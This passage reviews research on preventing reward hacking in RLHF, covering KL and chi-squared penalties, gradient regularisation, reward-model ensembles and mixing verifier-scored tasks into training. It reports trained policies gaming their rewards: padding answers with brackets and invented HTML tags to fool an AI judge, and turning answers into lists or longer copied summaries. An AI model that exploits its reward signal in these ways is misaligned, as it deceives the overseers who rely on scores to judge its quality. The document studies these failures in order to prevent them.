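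Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a case where the reference model writes a decent answer half the time, poor answers nearly half the time and, very rarely, either an excellent answer or a worthless one. The comparisons may include neither of the rare answers, so the reward model can rank the worthless one above the excellent one. With a weak KL penalty, DPO then moves heavily towards the worthless answer. A penalty strong enough to prevent this keeps the policy too close to the reference model, so it still writes too many poor answers. Their method, which changes one line of DPO, learns to favour the decent answer, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

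Their guarantee covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons and assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best value of β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The guarantee is better evidence for the form of the penalty than for any particular value of β.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how well the proxy tracks the gold reward before training. If r is the correlation between the two on the reference model's answers, and we measure each reward in its own standard deviations there, then

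gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

If the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 at a chi-squared divergence of 4 guarantees a gold gain of at least 1. If the policy reaches the same proxy gain at a divergence of 16, a gold gain is no longer guaranteed. The penalty can restrain the policy less when the correlation is stronger.

They tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five times with each of several penalty weights and reported the best weight for each kind of penalty.

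| | Median gold reward | Median win rate against the starting model | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | – | – |
| KL | 16.81 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |

GPT-4o mini judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rates. Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used, and even the better policies barely beat the model they started from. The main benefit of the chi-squared penalty was consistency, because one of the five runs with a KL penalty ended in reward hacking. Five runs are too few to show how often that would happen.

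Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that limiting each decision may not limit the combined effect of many decisions. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked much like the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the decisions did not improve on the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty that also counted changes in the patient's condition reduced the measured health risk by about a third. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chatbot reply, but they differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

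### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises large reward gradients rather than the policy's distance from its starting point. The gradient describes how the average reward would change if training slightly altered the policy's weights. Their method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the reward, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score.

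They reason that many exploits are narrow spikes in the reward. If adding a few brackets makes a wrong answer's score jump, the reward model is scoring two nearly identical answers very differently. Assuming that similar answers are similar in quality, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy in a flat region, where small changes have little effect on the reward, writes fewer such pairs, so the reward model should be more accurate on its answers.

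The calculation adds fairly little time to training. After finding the gradient, the algorithm moves the weights slightly in that direction, finds the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients as a correction. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

In the experiment on general instructions, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at all three policy sizes, with a win rate of 59.2% for the largest policy. A stronger test used school maths problems with known answers. Some policies trained on rewards from a rule-based verifier, which marked the result and the format, and others on scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

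| | Verifier, 0.5-billion policy | Verifier, 1.5-billion policy | Judge, 0.5-billion policy | Judge, 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty limited real learning when the smaller policy was trained with the verifier, lowering its score by 8 points. The larger policy's accuracy collapsed when it was trained with the judge and no penalty. Policies trained this way exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every setting, though the researchers ran the larger policies only once each.

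The length of the gradient also rose when the policy began to exploit the judge. It could therefore serve as another cheap warning sign.

However, flat regions aren't always safe. The proof assumes that answers are continuous and vary according to a normal distribution, which isn't true of text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong. They know of no reward model with such a region, but a general bias towards long or flattering answers may well produce one, because the score can rise gradually as the answers get worse. None of their tests used human judges, who would be the best check for such errors.

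### Setting the limit in practice

A value of β from another project is of little use, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward scores. Laidlaw and colleagues set their chi-squared weights as multiples of the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the reference model's answers, which makes settings easier to compare. A developer can also choose a target KL and adjust β during training to stay near it, as OpenAI did in its GPT-2 experiments.

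The reference model can stay fixed or change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. If scores differ by about a point, a β that small lets the optimal policy move almost without limit from the reference, so the number of training steps probably did more to limit the policy.

Replacing the reference model also weakens the penalty over time. Ackermann and colleagues show that, if training reaches the ideal solution in each period, training for i periods with a weight of β gives the same policy as training for one period with a weight of β/i. In the earlier example with β = 4, the overrated answer would reach 0.7% after one period, 5% after two and 75% after four.

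Real training gave better results than this in their summarisation experiments, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. Replacing the reference raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also helped two of the other three policies substantially and made almost no difference to the last. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not produce the same gains. The reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers late in each period, after the reward had stopped rising. A developer who replaces the reference should therefore keep training for a while after the reward levels off before each replacement. People should also check the policy first, because the penalty will no longer pull it back towards the older model.

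A KL budget is simpler, since training stops at a chosen distance. But the average KL can hide a serious problem on a few prompts. At β = 1, the overrated answer in the example produces a KL of 4.6 nats on its own prompt. If only one prompt in 100 has such an answer and the policy is otherwise unchanged, the average is 0.05 nats. Recording the largest increases in probability as well as the average would help reveal these cases. A tight budget doesn't prevent simple biases either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that policies with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

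Human audits are the best basis for choosing where to stop. A developer can train once with a weak penalty, save checkpoints at 5, 10, 15 and 20 nats, and have people compare each one with the checkpoint before it. Detecting a 60% preference in all three comparisons takes about 585 judgements. If people prefer the 10-nat checkpoint to the 15-nat one, the developer keeps the 10-nat one. Finding the best β by trial would instead need a separate training run for every value. The comparisons also show how much improvement a stricter limit would have prevented.

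Some developers now drop the penalty by setting β to zero. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams did this for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept the penalty to stabilise training. The maths results support dropping it when a verifier supplies the reward, but not when a learned model does. If one run uses both kinds of reward, a developer could apply the penalty only on prompts where a reward model or AI judge scores the response.

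## Scoring with several reward models

Scoring answers with several reward models, called an ensemble, can be more selective than a KL penalty because it can discourage only the answers whose scores look unreliable. Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds learn slightly different rules. They give similar scores to answers like those people compared, but their scores can differ widely on unfamiliar answers. A developer has reason to trust the scores less when they differ.

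### Combining the scores

The simplest rules take the mean or the minimum of the scores. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance.

The variance is the average squared difference between each score and the mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Here are three invented answers to one prompt, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
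|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.5, 2.2, 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| C | 3.4, 3.3, 3.2 | 3.30 | 3.2 | 3.30 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single high score, while the other two rules rank A higher. Now suppose people would like C least, but all three reward models overrate its confident tone. The scores for C are high and close together, so every rule ranks it first. No way of combining scores can detect an error that all the reward models share.

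The scores also need a common zero point, because each reward model sets its own arbitrarily. If the third model added 3 points to each answer here, A would score 2.1, 2.0 and 4.9, and B would score 4.5, 2.2 and 3.2. Choosing by minimum score would then favour B, although no model's ranking had changed. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues added a small term to the training loss in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

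The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ taken from another project may penalise variance far too much or too little.

### Reward models that differ only by seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most ensembles had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different seeds. In some experiments, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

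With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were reversed. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty led to no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but using the mean score led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels.

Under PPO, using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2, which also held back real improvement.

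The variance among the five scores is itself a useful warning sign. When policies trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance rose by about 2.5 times, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the policies towards answers that the reward models disagreed about.

Adding a fourth reward model to the ensemble improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little. Ensembles also helped when Coste and colleagues used reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, so the benefit wasn't limited to very small models. But randomly reversed labels are an easier test for an ensemble than human raters' mistakes, which often bias every reward model in the same direction.

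### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share the same pretrained network. To vary the pretraining as well, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. For two of their three tasks, they used existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of helpful replies.

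The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. These models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on.

With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. An even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons, also favoured the ensembles. After reinforcement learning, however, it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, probably because the larger model shared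 some errors with the reward models being tested.

Taking the mean score was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Coste and colleagues had found the opposite, so the choice of rule probably matters less than how different the reward models are.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining left several reward hacks in place:

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About 8% of the compared replies had a list format, but after training about half of the policy's did.
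- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which gave them less to get wrong.

The reward models in the ensemble rewarded the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble estimates its uncertainty well when familiar answers are close in quality, but can underestimate it far from the training data. For example, every reward model may apply the same slight preference for longer summaries to lengths that no rater saw.

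*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) has since explained both results mathematically. If reward models come from a random training process whose scores are correct on average, ideal training on the mean of n models achieves less gold reward than training on the gold standard itself, but the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the training process is biased, adding models makes the result more consistent but doesn't remove the bias, and the policy approaches the one that the biased average would produce.

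The theorem covers the mean, not the minimum or the variance penalty, and assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. Its bound also contains a constant that can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The theorem explains why ensembles help and where they stop helping, but it doesn't specify how many reward models a developer should train.

A simpler formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino consider m equally good models that each score a right and a wrong answer. The right answer's lead follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and c is the correlation between any two models' leads. The combined score then picks the right answer with probability

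Φ( √[ m / (σ² × (1 + c(m − 1))) ] ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 1, one model alone is right 84.1% of the time.

| Correlation | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 86.2% | 86.8% |

When the correlation between reward models is 0.5, five models already give most of the possible gain. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 helps more than adding any number of similar models.

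### Averaging weights instead of scores

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model, so scoring takes only as much compute as running one reward model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random in training). Some runs also started from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning. *WARM* then averaged the weights across the runs.

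Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, because weights in the same position can serve different functions in each. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough for averaging to work. Ramé and colleagues checked that averaging the weights of two reward models gave a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, weighted in the same proportions.

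On a summarisation task, an automatic judge preferred a policy trained against the averaged model to one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging more models, up to ten, also raised the peak of a separate control reward and delayed its collapse.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging reward models' weights is more robust to wrong labels than averaging their scores. Each run memorises mislabelled comparisons differently, and averaging the weights tends to cancel these differences, whereas averaging the scores retains them. But weight averaging requires the models to share pretraining, so it can't use the more varied reward models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. It also can't cancel a bias that every run learned. Wolf and colleagues found only a limited benefit when they averaged weights across refresh rounds.

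### What more recent comparisons have found

Ensembles have done less well as a baseline in newer work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared one reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones that had a similar total size and used a variance penalty. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won against reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the two smaller policy sizes, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the two larger. The last column shows the paper's own method, which uses one reward model.

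| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Three with variance penalty | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
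| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than one reward model on every summarisation test. On general instructions it prevented most of the damage from over-optimisation, but the policies hardly improved on their starting point. Splitting a fixed budget among smaller reward models puts the ensemble at a disadvantage, because larger ones are more resistant to over-optimisation. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since the ensemble still failed with the smallest policy when its reward models were larger. Several of the ensemble's results come from a single run.

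Ono and colleagues' method is for training that compares each answer's score with its group's average, as in Cooper. A scoring error does the most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average, so the method estimates how easily a small change in the reward model would move the answer to the other side.

The scoring head multiplies an answer's internal features by a set of weights and adds up the results. If those weights change by a total distance of at most ε, the answer's lead over the group's average can change by at most ε times the distance between its features and the group's average features. The method subtracts that worst case from a positive lead, and adds it to a negative one:

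adjusted lead = lead − (sign of lead) × ε × (distance from the group's average features).

If two answers both lead by 0.6, at distances of 3 and 12, and ε = 0.1, their adjusted leads are 0.3 and −0.6. Training then reinforces the first answer half as strongly as it would without the adjustment. It makes the second answer less likely, because that answer's high score depends heavily on the exact weights. In practice, the developer sets ε so that the leads of a chosen share of each batch, such as 40%, change sign.

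The calculation added almost no time to training. The reward model also kept ranking these policies' answers correctly about 60% of the time, while its accuracy under ordinary training fell towards 50%. But the method still failed with a very weak KL penalty, and another method beat it on one summarisation test, by 78.3% to 66.0%. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold standard, which a developer wouldn't have. If a reward model firmly overrates flattery, a flattering answer may still score higher than the others after any small change to the weights, so this method probably shares the ensembles' main weakness.

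### Building doubt into one reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model itself. Their version describes each answer by the strengths of a set of learned factors, θ₁ to θ_K, and gives each factor a weight, Φ₁ to Φ_K, that is the same for all answers:

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

The strengths and weights cannot be negative. Training learns a probability distribution for each instead of a single value, and pulls most of them towards zero. The aim is for a few factors to account for the scores, and for misleading ones, such as length, to get little or no weight.

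They compared this model with an ordinary reward model and an ensemble, all built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 40,000 comparisons. The figures measure accuracy on existing comparisons.

| Test | Ordinary | Ensemble | Bayesian non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
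| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The new model also did better than the ordinary one when up to 40% of the training labels were wrong. The gains were smaller when the starting model was better. The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model from 93.1% to 93.6%.

On a set of answers designed to expose length bias, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But Lamparth and colleagues found that a correlation across all answers can hide a bias among answers to the same prompt.

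Duan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against the improved reward model. Trivia accuracy rose by 39 points and reading comprehension by 17, which together account for nearly all of the net gain across eight standard tests. Three scores fell slightly. Training on general instructions is unlikely to teach that much trivia, so the policy may mainly have learned to present its answers in the format the test requires.

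They also had people judge the answers, which is unusual in research on ensembles and their alternatives. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote them. On average they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original Llama model 31%, and called the rest ties. One expert was close to evenly split, at 52% to 42%. Because the comparison was with the model before training, it shows that training helped, but not that the new reward model did better than an ordinary one would have.

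### Fitting the ensemble to trusted judgements

The mean gives every reward model an equal say, even if one is usually wrong. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino instead fit the weights to a small set of trusted judgements:

1. Sample several answers to each of about 200 prompts.
2. Mark every answer by the trusted standard.
3. Score the answers with each model in the pool.
4. Adjust the models' weights until the weighted total favours the answers with the best marks.

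A reward model's weight can be negative. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. The fitted weight turned negative once the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing. The negative weight counted against the answer the reward model ranked highest, which raised accuracy.

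A second test combined four small language models, rather than reward models, to choose among answers to school maths problems. Each model scored an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The table shows accuracy when different models wrote the answers, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers.

| Model writing the answers | One answer, no selection | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
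| Gemma-3, 1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2, 1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Fitting the weights helped a great deal except when the strongest model wrote the answers. A shortcut that calculated the weights directly from the models' average scores and correlations was less reliable. With Gemma's answers, it did no better than picking an answer at random.

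These experiments only selected among finished answers. A policy trained against the weighted score could move to answers for which the weights no longer hold, and a negative weight on a reward model would then reward whatever that model scores badly. A developer would therefore have to refit the weights at each refresh round. The method also takes more marking than the small number of prompts suggests, because 200 answers to each of 200 prompts require 40,000 marks. A program can do that for maths problems, but with human raters a developer would need to settle for a few answers per prompt.

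### What it costs, and how to make the models differ

At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, and five take up 70. Memory is often a bigger obstacle than time, since scoring answers is usually much faster than writing them. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) couldn't run PPO with three full reward models because all three had to be loaded at once.

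| Method | Reward models to train | Held in memory during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of five | Five | Five |
| Weight averaging | Five | One |
| One network with several scoring heads | One | One, plus small heads |
| One network with several small add-ons | One set of add-ons per member | One, plus the add-ons |
| Bayesian non-negative model | One | One, slightly larger |
| Sign robustness | One | One |

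Ensembles whose members share one network take less compute and can still work well. The same 2024 study trained small add-ons to a shared network (low-rank adaptation) and got higher win rates than with a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three scoring heads reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. But neither result shows that members sharing one network would catch the hacks that separately pretrained models missed.

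Training reward models with different seeds and data orders is the easiest way to make them differ, but the least effective. Giving each model only part of the comparisons makes it less accurate, which is why Coste and colleagues trained all of theirs on the full set. Pretraining several language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers, but they can start from existing open models of different families. They then need to put the scores on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each reward model's average score on the reference model's answers to the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different family than the policy sometimes produced much worse policies, so a mixed ensemble needs testing before it replaces a good single model.

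An audit can show whether the models make different errors. Suppose two reward models each choose the wrong answer in 30% of 400 pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 36 pairs. If both are wrong on 100, the second model adds little protection. The labels should be the majority choice of several raters, because one rater's careless choice would count as an error for both models.

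Combining reward models trained on the same comparisons does not correct mistakes in those comparisons, since every model can learn them. To correct them, at least one reward model has to learn from different judgements, such as experts' verdicts on whether an answer is correct.

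## Mixing checkable tasks into training

Ensembles and limits on how far a policy can move make it less likely to exploit a reward model, but the policy still learns from that model's scores. For maths, code and other checkable tasks, a developer can use a verifier's scores instead. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it as a separate stage, after the policy had learned from comparisons. Many developers now train one policy with a verifier for checkable tasks and a reward model for open-ended ones.

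Mixing checkable tasks into training could keep the policy accurate while it learns to score well with the reward model. It could also reduce how much the policy trains against the reward model's errors, and a fall in accuracy on those tasks could alert the developer to a problem. But it can't correct the reward model's scores on open-ended prompts. A reward model that overrates flattery in answers about careers will still do so however many maths problems the policy solves. Retraining the reward model on a verifier's marks, as Cooper does, is a separate technique.

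### Choosing a scorer for each prompt

The basic procedure is:

1. Sort the prompts by whether a program can mark the answers.
2. Have the policy write a group of answers to each prompt.
3. Mark the answers to checkable prompts with a verifier, and score the others with the reward model.
4. Put the two kinds of score on comparable scales.
5. Update the policy on a batch that contains both kinds of prompt.
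6. Record the average reward for each kind separately, since a combined average can rise while one of them falls.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version of this approach. DeepSeek used rules to check maths answers, which the policy had to give in a set format, and test cases to check code. For questions whose known answer could take many forms, a reward model judged whether the policy's answer matched it. The reward model judged quality without a known answer only on prompts such as creative writing. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they are harder to exploit, although verifiers also have weaknesses.

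The Allen Institute for AI gives the full mix for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). These are the prompts for the version that reasons at length before answering:

| Kind of prompt | What scores the answer | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions, such as a word limit | Functions that check each constraint | 30,186 | 29% |
| Maths | A program that compares the result with the known answer | 30,186 | 29% |
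| Code | Test cases | 23,110 | 22% |
| General chat | An AI judge, with a reference answer where one exists | 21,387 | 20% |

An answer to an open-ended prompt can also have checkable parts. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a reward model compares open-ended answers, but an answer with invented references or links gets no reward. This removes the incentive to invent them without changing the reward model.

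Sorting the prompts seems worthwhile even with a strong reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that when NVIDIA left maths prompts in the stage that used a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the score on AIME 2025, a difficult competition for American school students, fell by 2%. The loss is small, but avoiding it takes almost no extra work when the answers are already known.

### Putting the scores on comparable scales

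Many training algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for its group. If a verifier gives 1 for a right maths answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half the answers are right, each score is 0.5 above or below the average. Suppose a reward model gives four chat answers 22, 18, 10 and 2. These scores differ from their average by +9, +5, −3 and −11, so the chat prompts would change the policy far more than the maths prompts. Dividing the reward model's scores by 20 reduces the differences to +0.45, +0.25, −0.15 and −0.55, which are similar in size to the verifier's.

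*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used that divisor. A fixed divisor is simple, but a suitable value depends on the reward model and may change if the spread of scores changes during training. A reward's influence depends on the spread of its scores within each group, not on the range of possible scores. An AI judge that scores from 0 to 1 but gives nearly every answer between 0.7 and 0.8 will have much less influence than a verifier.

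Some algorithms divide each answer's lead over its group's average score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This automatically puts all prompts on the same scale, but it also enlarges trivial differences between chat answers. Among maths problems, it gives extra weight to those that are too easy or too hard, which is why the Olmo developers left this step out. If only one answer in 16 is right, that answer leads the average by 0.94, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that into 3.9. A right answer in a group where half the answers are right gets 1.

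DPO avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the two answers in a pair, not how much better one is. The scores affect the choice of pairs but not the size of the reward.

Scaling is more delicate when one prompt needs both scorers. NVIDIA's developers found that training on a verifier for precise instructions made general answer quality worse. A badly written summary could earn full marks for staying under 300 words. For one group of models, they therefore combined the two scores:

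reward = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^−z) if the answer meets every constraint, and 0 if it doesn't,

where z is the answer's reward model score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here are four invented answers:

| Reward model score | Meets the constraints? | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | 0 |
| 9 | Yes | 1.61 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.39 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.21 |

The highest-scoring answer gets no reward because it broke a constraint. The reward model changes the rewards of the other answers by less than one point, so it can never outweigh the verifier. But its ranking still determines which acceptable answer gets the most reward, even when that ranking is wrong.

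### An experiment in which chat training damaged maths

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on both chat prompts and maths problems. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored the answers. A program checked the maths answers against known results. The Llama model wrote new answers throughout training and learned from pairs of them by DPO. Each chat pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and each maths pair contained a right answer and a wrong one.

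In the mixed run, every batch contained both maths and chat prompts. About half of the maths problems produced no training pair because the policy's attempts were all right or all wrong, so the researchers supplied twice as many maths prompts (100,000) as chat prompts (50,000). Other developers can set their mix the same way, by counting only the prompts that produce a training signal.

MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems. In Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with answers from an early GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for answer length.

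| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| Both, mixed | 57.3 | 57.1 | 65.6 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 | 71.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 | 78.8 |

Chat training alone lowered the policy's MATH500 score by 12 points, while mixed training raised it by 10, nearly as much as training on maths alone. These differences are far too large to be chance, given standard errors of about 1.5 points. The verifier clearly preserved correctness on the kind of task it checked.

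The improvement on chat, from 50.4 to 57.1 on Arena-Hard, is harder to interpret because it may come partly or wholly from more chat training. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, whereas the mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts and could last ten times as long. The researchers also chose the mixed run's checkpoint by maths accuracy and reward together, but the chat-only run's by reward alone, which probably widened the difference in maths.

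The run that trained on chat and then maths gives a cleaner result because its second stage used no chat prompts and no reward model. Its Arena-Hard score still rose in that stage, from 50.4 to 62.3. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest the score rose because the chat tests include maths and coding questions. If so, the improvement is real, but it doesn't mean that the reward model's scores for essays or advice had become less of a problem.

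GPT-4o judged these chat answers, and the other experiments on mixing also relied on AI judges. An AI judge may favour the same long or confident answers as the reward model, so these results are only indirect evidence about the gap between a reward model and people. In the chat experiments, the policy learned to write longer answers, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's length bias. They corrected for length only when choosing a checkpoint, so the bias remained in the training reward.

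Maths training also greatly reduced the variety of the policy's word choices, more than chat training did. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a loss of variety reduced what later refresh rounds could add, so developers who mix in checkable tasks should track variety.

### An experiment in which chat training improved maths

Yin and colleagues found no such damage. They used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which had not yet been through chat training. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored the chat answers. Each single-stage run used 5,000 prompts, so a mixed run had 2,500 of each kind. The two-stage runs used 5,000 in each stage. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model judged the chat answers.

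| Training | MATH500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths with a verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Mixed, with a verifier for maths | 81.0 | 14.1 | 76.3 | 46.5 |
| Mixed, with the reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Maths, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 80.3 | 48.8 |
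| Chat, then maths | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.2 | 52.2 |

Chat training alone raised the MATH500 score almost as much as maths training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths or statistics. There was therefore no loss of accuracy for a verifier to prevent. Mixing in verifier-marked maths raised the score from 79.2 to 81.0, a difference of nine problems out of 500. Two runs of the other mixture, which differed only in their random seed, scored 80.6 and 78.6, so the nine-problem difference could easily be chance. The verifier may have helped more on the harder AIME problems, but there are only 90 of them.

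Most of the fall in the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 46.5 probably comes from having half as many chat prompts, rather than from adding maths. Training on 3,000 chat prompts alone gave a score of 46.4, almost the same as training on 2,500 chat prompts and 2,500 maths problems. A developer who adds maths without removing any chat prompts might therefore lose little. The choice of scorer also mattered. When the reward model scored the maths answers instead of the verifier, the AlpacaEval score was 54.0. That 7.5-point difference is much larger than the 1.5-point difference between the two seeds.

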